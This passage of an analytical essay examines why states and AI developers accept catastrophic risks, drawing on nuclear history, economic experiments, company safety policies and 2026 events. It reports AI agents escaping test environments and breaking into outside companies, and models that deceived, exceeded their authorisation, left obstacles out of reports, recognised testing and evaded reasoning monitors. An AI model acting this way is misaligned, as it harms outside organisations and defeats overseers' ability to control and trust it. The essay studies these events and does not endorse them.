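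If most of the physicists shared Bethe's view that ignition was practically impossible, Trinity is weak evidence that people will accept a known catastrophic risk. Even if Buck's account is accurate, the risk was tiny compared with the thresholds in the examples above. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 deaths on average. That is close to the number of Americans who died taking Iwo Jima a few months earlier, although the estimate leaves out everyone who would never have been born.

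The physicists could also have made a mistake, as American weapon designers did in 1954. The designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium in the bomb would behave. The physicists' calculation ruled out ignition, so the atmosphere could have ignited only if that calculation was seriously wrong. The chance of such an error is hard to estimate and may have been more than three in a million. The chance of ignition was lower, because the atmosphere might not have been able to burn even if the calculation was wrong.

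The Trinity test is more useful as an example of how a race can continue after its original reason has gone. Many of the scientists had joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. In late 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found that Germany was nowhere near having one, and Germany surrendered two months before the test. The work went on, partly because the United States was still at war with Japan. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), a later version of the paper by Emery and colleagues, uses the wartime race for the bomb as an illustration and notes that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability at the expense of safety.

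President Dwight Eisenhower faced a choice closer to the wartime one. American planners feared that a surprise attack could kill the president or cut off communications before anyone ordered a response. Between 1957 and 1959, Eisenhower authorized certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach the president in time. This made it harder for the Soviet Union to escape retaliation by destroying Washington, but it also meant that a commander could start a nuclear war by mistake.

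Declassified records of a 1958 meeting show that Eisenhower worried about someone down the chain of command doing something foolish. In January 1961, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned Eisenhower's successor, John F. Kennedy, in a memo that a subordinate commander who faced a large Soviet attack and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the delegated authority in place. Both presidents knew catastrophe was possible, could not say which commander or incident might cause it, and delegated anyway. However, they were delegating to officers whose training and loyalties they understood fairly well, and neither president appears to have quantified the risk.

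The Soviet Union went further towards automation with Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985 and is known in the West as the "dead hand". David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it worked. Soviet leaders could activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, the decision to retaliate passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version but rejected it.

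Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet Perimeter system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that such systems might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. In Hoffman's account, officers still had to decide whether to launch, so Perimeter is only a partial precedent. It may even have made a hasty war less likely, because a leader who is sure that retaliation will follow a real attack has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Soviet leaders may therefore have accepted a small chance that Perimeter would go wrong in order to reduce the larger danger of launching on a false alarm.

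A government that accepts a small risk during a crisis may keep it for decades. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) examines how states adopted the atomic bomb for its perceived benefits and then became locked into relying on it, even though that reliance is likely to lead to catastrophe in the long run. For example, a 1% annual risk adds up to about 63% over a century, but a leader who expects to be in office for five years faces a total risk of less than 5% in that time.

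### Cases of restraint

Governments have also given up some speed in return for more control. In June 1962, Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons stationed with allied forces in Europe. A crew cannot arm a locked weapon without a code from higher command. The locks make it harder for a rogue officer, a thief or an allied government to use a weapon, but the code might not arrive when the president wants the weapon used.

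Some commanders resented the trade-off. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that the Air Force had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to a row of zeros and left them that way until 1977. The Air Force disputed his account. If Blair was right, the Air Force had quietly made a safeguard chosen by political leaders useless.

The locks lowered the risk of unauthorised use while reducing readiness only slightly. They didn't require the United States to give up the weapons or trust the Soviet Union, so a president could order them even at the height of the Cold War. Their closest equivalent in military AI would be a control that lets people stop a system without making it much less effective in battle.

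The United States and China have also made a promise about AI. President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to both governments' accounts, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement provides no way to verify compliance and does not cover AI systems that might warn of an attack or recommend a response. A person could keep formal control while relying on an AI system for everything they know about the situation.

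Each side gives up little by keeping the promise made in Lima while it expects enough of its missiles to survive a first strike, because its leaders then have time to decide. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts worry about AI that could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would make waiting far more dangerous. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such a search. But leaders who wrongly believe their missiles are vulnerable may still want to fire quickly, which would make the promise harder to keep.

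### Autonomous weapons in Ukraine

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, both armies jam the radio link between drones and their pilots. A drone that depends on its pilot until the last moment often crashes or misses. Manufacturers have responded by adding software that locks on to a target the pilot chooses on the screen, then steers the drone for the last stretch of the flight even if the signal fails.

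Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another US think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation of this kind could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints, 100 drones would hit 75 targets instead of 15. These figures are estimates, not results from a controlled trial, and may be optimistic, but an outnumbered army would find even a much smaller gain hard to refuse.

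Bondar also found that people still made the important decisions and that Ukraine was not yet using fully autonomous weapons in 2025. Delegating the last stretch of a flight endangers people near the target if the software follows the wrong vehicle, but one such mistake would not be a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war. Ukraine's experience therefore doesn't show how much catastrophic risk either government would accept. It is mainly evidence about the effect of competition. Jamming makes human control less useful, and each army gains by handing more of the flight to a machine, whatever its enemy does.

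An army could come under pressure to delegate more to software. If jamming forced drone pilots to choose targets earlier, when the picture was less clear, the army could do better by letting the software choose. If it wanted to send hundreds of drones at once, it might not have enough pilots to choose a target for each. Each step could look like a small change from the last, and an army that refused to take one would lose soldiers it might have saved.

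### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the US defence department fell out with Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, over the company's restrictions on using its Claude models in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In February, Anthropic rejected a request from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to remove these restrictions, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper article based on reports by Reuters and Al Jazeera. The armed forces had already used Claude in classified systems, reportedly including in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

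On 3 March, Hegseth issued two orders, each under a different law, barring Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic challenged both. In August, a federal court in California struck down one as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI policy, according to another law firm's analysis, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

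The Washington court split two to one. Steptoe reports that the majority relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had objected that an operation the department was considering would break the company's terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that the law covered such a risk even if the supplier had no hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought the law required hostile intent.

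Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its model after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority attributed the order to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public statements, and accepted that no less restrictive measure would have addressed the department's concern.

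The department had a real concern about delegation, since an agent that stops in the middle of a battle may be worse than no agent. But an agent that never refuses can carry out a mistaken or unlawful order faster than people could. A government could try to reduce both dangers by agreeing in advance which tasks a system will not do and keeping it out of operations that might require them. It would then have to accept running some operations without the system.

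The court rulings do not show that the department estimated a chance of catastrophe and decided to accept it. The restriction on surveillance has little to do with an AI system going out of control, and the argument over weapons was largely about who decides how the military uses a product. The case is better evidence of what a supplier can lose by limiting the use of its product. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, although no court has confirmed that figure. A supplier that expects such losses has more reason to drop its limits, especially if a competitor would take the contract without such limits.

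In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

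## Whether people and AI developers take risks they know about

A principal may refuse a gamble it should expect to gain from, or take one it should expect to lose. Experimenters can set the risk exactly but can stake only small sums. AI companies rarely state the odds they are acting on when they make decisions that could affect everyone.

### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of strangers play competing technology companies. They recruited 471 people online, and the 340 who finished each earned £2 plus a bonus of up to £5.

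In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved the player's company one step forward. Unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and paid a little more straight away. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, and the company that had gone furthest won a prize worth £2. But the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

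The table gives a player's average earnings from the race when both players stick to one choice throughout, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Both safe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £0.11 | £2.19 | £1.22 |
| 60% | £1.18 | £0.11 | £0.97 | £0.54 |
| 90% | £1.18 | £0.11 | £0.24 | £0.14 |

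When the maximum risk is 10%, unsafe development has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. When it is 60% or 90%, the race is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by doing what the rival does.

After the first round, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. One caption in the paper reverses this difference, but the averages and regression estimates both show more unsafe choices at 10%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their choices in a separate gambling task would predict how they raced. The data supported neither prediction. The first may have failed because the race was a stag hunt at both risk levels.

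The result in the paper's title came from analyses the two researchers had not planned. The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. Among players who had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe.

The evidence that falling behind increases risk-taking is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter. This estimate barely passed the usual test of statistical significance in one analysis (p = 0.048) and failed it in another (p = 0.113). But when a player had just chosen unsafe and the rival safe, being ahead went with slightly more risk-taking. A researcher who tries several unplanned analyses has a fair chance of getting one result like this by luck, so the paper's title overstates the evidence.

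The experiment also can't show that competition makes people reckless, because it had no comparison group of people developing without a rival.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The setback in that race hurt only the winner. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied a disaster that hits everyone. They put people in groups of ten and gave each person 20 chips. Each of the first ten chips a person gave up cost them 10 cents, and each one after that cost €1. Every chip given up also returned 5 cents to each member. If the group gave up fewer than 150 chips in total, the disaster struck and every member lost €15.

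Other groups knew only that the target lay somewhere between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. This uncertainty gives each member an incentive to keep chips. Suppose a group has agreed to give up 150 chips, and one member considers keeping a €1 chip. If the target is known to be exactly 150, that member saves €1 but causes a €15 loss. When the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200, keeping the chip raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which costs the member 15 cents on average. The member also loses the 5-cent return from giving up the chip, for a net gain of 80 cents. The ten members together lose an average of €2 so that one of them can save €1.

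Uncertainty about the target therefore turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Consistent with this, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups that knew the target usually reached it, while groups that didn't almost always suffered the disaster. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

AI developers are more like the groups with the uncertain target. If everyone knew how much computing power would produce a system that nobody could control, each developer could see that reaching that limit would be ruinous. Since nobody knows the limit, each new model seems to add only a little risk. Unlike the people in the experiment, developers also disagree about the range in which the limit might fall. That could make cooperation even harder, although a developer that believes the limit is very close has more reason to stop.

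### Delegating to an artificial player

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos et al., 2022) tested whether delegation affects cooperation. Participants played in groups of six, and each started with 40 units of money. Each group had to contribute 120 units, half of its total, over ten rounds. If it fell short, its members had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept.

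Some people chose their own contribution in every round. Others picked a simple program before the first round, such as one that always contributed the same amount or one that responded to what the rest of the group had given. The program then played for them, and they could not intervene.

Groups that delegated to programs contributed more and averted the loss more often. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and programs. Participants also wrongly expected the programs to contribute less than people. The researchers suggested that delegation worked as a commitment, because someone who is angry at a stingy group member in the sixth round cannot retaliate if a program is already making the contributions.

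This result supports the old idea in strategic delegation that a principal can gain by limiting its own later choices. The experiment did not test delegation to a risky AI system, because the programs were simple and did what the experimenters said they would. The danger came from the group's failure to contribute, and delegating reduced that danger.

### What small payments can show

In the race experiment, a winner who suffered a setback kept the £2 fee but earned nothing from the race. A player who always chose safe development and lost to an unsafe rival earned about 11p from the race. The setback was therefore only slightly worse than losing, so the players were in much the same position as the wartime leader for whom defeat is as bad as catastrophe.

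Participants could lose only what the experimenters had given them, and nobody outside the experiment could lose anything. The amount of risk they took for £2 therefore does not show how much risk of a real catastrophe they would accept.

Experiments with small payments are better evidence of how people respond to a change in the rules. Making the target uncertain changed which choice paid better, and it would do the same if each chip were worth €1 million. With that much at stake, people might think harder and consult lawyers or a board of directors, but they would still have an incentive to hold back a chip.

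### What the leaders of AI companies have said

Several people who run AI companies have said publicly that AI could end in catastrophe. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has put the chance that humanity is annihilated at 10% to 20%. Hassabis has said only that the chance is not zero.

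These are offhand estimates, and "really badly" could cover outcomes that people would survive. Still, if a company believed the risk was 25% and its rivals were holding back, continuing would be rational only if a catastrophe were less than three times as bad as winning is good. Few people would accept that ratio for human extinction.

The answer is different for a company that thinks its rivals will build the technology anyway. If the rivals already create a 25% risk and the payoffs are again 1, −1 and −9, the company gains by joining as long as it adds less than about 8 percentage points to that risk. Amodei's figure is therefore consistent with Anthropic's work if he believes that most of the danger would exist without Anthropic.

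Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 in which an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said that he would prefer a joint pause and that it would be better for the world, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

Hassabis's answer is weak evidence that he is in a stag hunt, where no player has a reason to cheat if the others stop. A company that planned to cheat would also have good reason to call for a pause. Amodei's concern about enforcement suggests that he thinks at least one competitor would cheat.

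### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Most large developers have published policies on what they will do if their models become dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists commitments to halt development among the features the policies share. Under these commitments, a developer would stop if a dangerous ability appeared before it had suitable protections in place.

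OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, sets two levels of dangerous ability. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Because "sufficiently minimized" is not expressed as a probability, outsiders cannot compare it with a private threshold.

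The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The same reasoning leads a principal to weigh the risk it adds and ignore the total. Suppose that releasing a model without safeguards would create a 5% chance of a devastating cyberattack. If a rival has already released a similar model, a second release might add only one percentage point to the risk, because criminals would already have the tool they need. Adding a safeguard might then no longer be worth months of delay.

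The reasoning is good when the risk is misuse by criminals, but much weaker when the risk is a system escaping control on its own, because a second such system adds its own chance of escaping whatever the first one does. If several companies adopted similar clauses, the least careful developer could also cause all the others to loosen their rules, although OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would limit how far it could loosen its own.

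In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its policy a pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A month earlier, Amodei had said he would prefer a joint pause, but also that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These positions are consistent in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate only if it expects the others to do the same.

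The new policy also resembles the behaviour of the leader in *Racing to the precipice*, which can take more precautions when it is further ahead. The policy is direct evidence that competition affects what a developer is willing to promise, but weaker evidence of what the developer would have done, since a company can break a pledge, or pause without having made one.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

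In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply its rules to a model at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that its new model, Astra, was the first to reach that level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model went first to a limited set of organisations and would reach all paying ChatGPT subscribers over the following days. OpenAI restricted its dangerous cyber capabilities more tightly. Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get them in full.

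OpenAI's framework allows a release once the company judges that its safeguards are good enough, so this release did not break it. The release is still one of the clearest cases of a developer knowingly putting a dangerous system into use. OpenAI had named the danger and published its reasons for thinking the danger was under control, but it did not publish how likely it thought it was to be wrong.

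### Pauses and a cancelled model

The same company had just paused some of its training for much of August. In July, its AI agents had escaped from a test environment while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity exam, and had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by stopping reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it ran smaller tests.

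OpenAI said the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays. It also extended its automatic monitoring, which added about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. Staff were to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false. Mia Glaese, the company's head of research, told reporters that OpenAI was committed to higher standards even when they slowed its development, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*.

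Anthropic found similar problems. In July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, it said that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. At the end of August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

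OpenAI stopped again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it paused all training of its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company also suspended internal use of these models and resumed both on 1 October.

A week after that pause began, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described the decision as part of a wider industry push to slow down until safety measures catch up. According to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company cancelled the release because the model was more prone than earlier ones to deceive and to go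 beyond what it was supposed to do. Jackson gave OpenAI credit for a decision it had apparently made alone, but objected to a private company being the one to make it.

These decisions are strong evidence against the view that developers ignore known risks, because a company that cared only about beating its rivals would probably not have withheld a finished model. But most of the decisions followed a clear warning sign, and a catastrophic risk may come without one. OpenAI paused after its agents broke out, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in tests.

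### What has happened since October

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and the company says it fixed the flaws before it resumed training. It also cut the models off from the live internet.

In late October, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published the results of an earlier pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

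OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the company compared the model favourably with Anthropic's best, days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety assessment of its new model. The model is again at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It is also the first model at the High level for self-improvement, the category for models that could help to build better ones, that OpenAI has released outside the company. It scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

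The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the pauses and the cancelled model as part of a policy of pacing development, and said that the new requirements slow releases. GPT-6.2 Astra shows how this policy has worked so far. OpenAI delayed one model by some weeks, then released another with more dangerous abilities after deciding that its safeguards had caught up.

Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model, planned for November, by at least six weeks. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

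He did not want to go much further. In the essay announcing the delay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing in part that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In January he had said he would prefer a pause that every competitor joined, so he may simply doubt that authoritarian states would join. But his other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that he thinks it can be built safely, would apply even if those states joined.

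Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian article based on reporting by Axios, says that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic find some unreleased models harder to control than earlier ones and were debating whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until people can control them reliably. Neither company has announced a general halt. Keeping a model in the laboratory would still leave some of the danger, as Anthropic pointed out. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, came from inside OpenAI.

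### Why developers go ahead and why they stop

Competition explains some of this record. Anthropic made its willingness to pause depend on the size of its lead, and OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards after a rival's release. Competition cannot explain all of it, because both companies also slowed down without an agreement.

Competition may explain why the pauses were short. Amodei described six weeks as a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in all. A company three months ahead would lose a little over a quarter of its lead in that time, even if all its progress stopped. Pausing may also have been less of a competitive disadvantage than usual in the summer of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed break-ins by their models between July and early August, so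 each could expect the others to spend time on repairs.

Another possibility is that the leaders do not really believe in the risk. Warnings are easy to issue, and they can make a company's product sound powerful. What a company gives up is better evidence of its leaders' beliefs. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a finished model, so its leaders are probably not completely indifferent. But its pauses followed break-ins, and a manager could be certain that AI agents will break into other companies' computers and still doubt that they will ever kill everyone. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders think about the risk of extinction.

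A developer may also take the risk seriously and believe that its own system would be safer than a rival's. Suppose it thinks that a rival's victory would bring a 25% chance of catastrophe and its own victory 15%. If it has an even chance of winning, joining the race lowers the risk from 25% to 20%, so by its own estimate racing makes the world safer. This is a version of Tan's saviour premium, and it would allow a leader to sincerely state alarming odds and still keep building. Amodei's remark about authoritarian states suggests similar reasoning, although a person could also fear what such a state would do with an AI system that worked perfectly.

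A developer's confidence in its safety methods is only as reliable as the tests behind it. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, citing a test based on the Hugging Face incident. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI built the test itself and compared Astra only with its own earlier model, so the result cannot show that Astra is safer than a competitor's system. OpenAI then withheld the next version because it did badly on alignment tests. A developer that trusts its safety methods should expect such surprises, and should put less trust in good scores from a model that may detect that it is being tested.

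Fear of lawsuits and lost customers would also make a company careful. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and each of them might sue or take its business elsewhere. According to Bloomberg, the company was also dissatisfied with how well GPT-6.1 Astra stayed within its authorisation and how it reported its work to the user. These were commercial problems as well as safety problems, because few businesses would pay for an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misleads them about the results.

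Fear of bad publicity gives a company a reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason not to disclose them. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, and that Google disclosed it in September after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. This motive for prevention is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company would not expect lawsuits after a disaster that nobody survived.

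These explanations would be easier to tell apart if a developer paused for a long time while a rival was close behind and it had no public failure to repair. Fear of customers would not explain such a pause very well, and the contest motive would discourage it. Anthropic's delay is the closest case, since no incident prompted it and leading competitors were probably only months away. But some of the work protects Anthropic as well as the public, because it makes the company's technology harder to steal. The company also raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, and its new shareholders had reason to want it to move fast and avoid scandal.

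## The cost that falls on others

When the farmer burns stubble on a dry day, the farmer's own expected loss of $2,000 is the private cost of the risk. The social cost is $102,000, because it also includes the rest of the village's expected loss of $100,000. A private threshold is based only on the private cost.

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou drew this distinction by comparing what an investment earns for the investor with what it adds for everybody. The two differ when someone paid to serve one person also helps or harms others, who can't be charged for the help or compensated for the harm. Pigou's examples of harm include factory smoke that dirties a town's washing and a landowner's rabbits that overrun the farm next door. In another example, English financiers lend to a foreign government, which uses the money for a war it could not otherwise have fought.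 The financiers collect their interest while the war makes the world poorer, and Pigou thought the investment might well do more harm than good.

Some losses to other people are not social costs. Some writers had argued that railways should compensate the canals whose traffic they took. Pigou called this kind of argument a fallacy, because customers gain as much from lower prices as the older producers lose.

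A hasty AI developer can hurt a competitor in two ways. It may take the competitor's market, which only moves a prize from one company to another. The contest motive is the desire for this gain. The developer may also raise the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin both companies. The hazard externality is the part of this added risk that falls on others.

### When a second racer joins

In the race with payoffs of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for a catastrophe, one state is already building a system with a 10% risk of catastrophe. A second state could build its own, with a separate 10% risk, which would raise the total risk to 19%. Eight other states take no part and get 0 whoever wins, but −9 in a catastrophe.

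As before, the second state expects −1.80 if it stays out. If it joins, it expects 19% of −9, or −1.71, so it gains 0.09 by joining.

That small gain is the difference between a gain from the contest and a loss from added risk. There is a 90% chance that the first state's system causes no catastrophe, and in that case joining turns certain defeat into an even chance of victory, an improvement of 1, so the expected gain is 0.90. Joining also adds nine percentage points of risk, which gives the entrant an expected loss of 9% of 9, or 0.81. The table shows what happens to everyone else.

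| | Contest | Added risk | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant | +0.90 | −0.81 | +0.09 |
| First racer | −0.90 | −0.81 | −1.71 |
| Eight bystanders | 0 | −6.48 | −6.48 |
| All ten states | 0 | −8.10 | −8.10 |

The entrant's contest gain of 0.90 is a transfer from the first racer. The added risk reduces the ten states' combined payoff by 8.10, and states other than the entrant bear 7.29 of that loss. The entrant's net gain is 0.09, a ninetieth of the ten states' combined loss. Carlier and Davidson conjectured that delegating could benefit a principal while leaving humanity worse off, and with these payoffs it does.

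The 8.10 is only the expected loss from the second state joining a race that the first will run anyway. If neither state built a system, all ten would get 0. When both build, each of the ten expects −1.71, so the expected loss from the whole race is 17.10.

Bystanders may also care who wins, perhaps because one racer is a democracy and the other a dictatorship. Joining gives the entrant a 40.5% chance of winning without a catastrophe, but the added risk lowers each bystander's expected payoff by 0.81. A bystander therefore gains only if it values a win by the entrant more than 2 above a win by the first racer. The entrant's own enmity is 2, so an ally that cares half as much about who wins as the entrant does would prefer the entrant to stay out.

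### A developer that would die too

A factory owner can avoid the factory's smoke by living upwind, but an AI developer would die in a human extinction along with everyone else. That may seem to give the developer enough reason to be careful.

The objection is partly right, because the entrant does count its own loss of 0.81 and would stay out for its own sake if joining raised the total risk above 20%. But it leaves out the other nine-tenths of the damage. Tan makes the same point about two players who would both be ruined. Each counts only its own loss, D, although together they lose 2D, so they deploy too early even though neither ignores the danger. Tan's total covers only the players. In the ten-state example, the total loss from a catastrophe is 10D.

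The entrant would stay out if its own loss were large enough, so the hazard externality changes its decision only when that loss is too small to deter it.

A little concern for others would also stop a developer that barely expects to profit, but it may not stop one that expects a larger profit. The entrant has only 0.09 to gain, so it would stay out if it gave the bystanders' losses more than 1.4% of the weight it gives its own. If its system were safer and raised the total risk to just 15%, it would gain 0.45 and the bystanders would lose 3.60. It would then stay out only if it gave their losses more than 12.5% of the weight it gives its own.

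### How much faster competing developers go

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculated how much the contest and the hazard externality could speed up a race between three AI developers. The race covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each of the three developers chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. It spends 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Going slower gives safety research more time, which makes each later level of capability less dangerous, but the developer also spends longer at each level. A catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, all three keep their businesses and one also wins a prize. A one-year head start over a rival multiplies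 a developer's odds of winning the prize against that rival by 2.5.

Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). If the three developers could set one shared pace, a month's delay would cost them only the interest on profits that arrive a month later, which Gan puts at 0.25%. They would accept the delay whenever it lowered H by more than 0.0025, or 0.25% in Gan's units.

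A developer that chooses alone also loses ground in the contest. A month's delay costs it 0.25% in interest and 2.5% in poorer chances of the prize, or 2.75% in all. Since it slows only one of the three systems, the hazard falls by only a third as much as it would if all three slowed down. That reduction would benefit its two rivals equally, but the developer counts only its own benefit. So it waits only if a month's delay by all three would lower the hazard by more than three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. The general formula for this hurdle is

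Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly interest rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how strongly a head start affects who wins.

The table shows the outcome with both forces, with only one, and with neither. The 37-month figure is calculated from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and Gan reports the other figures directly.

| Forces at work | Hurdle for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
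|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (a race) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
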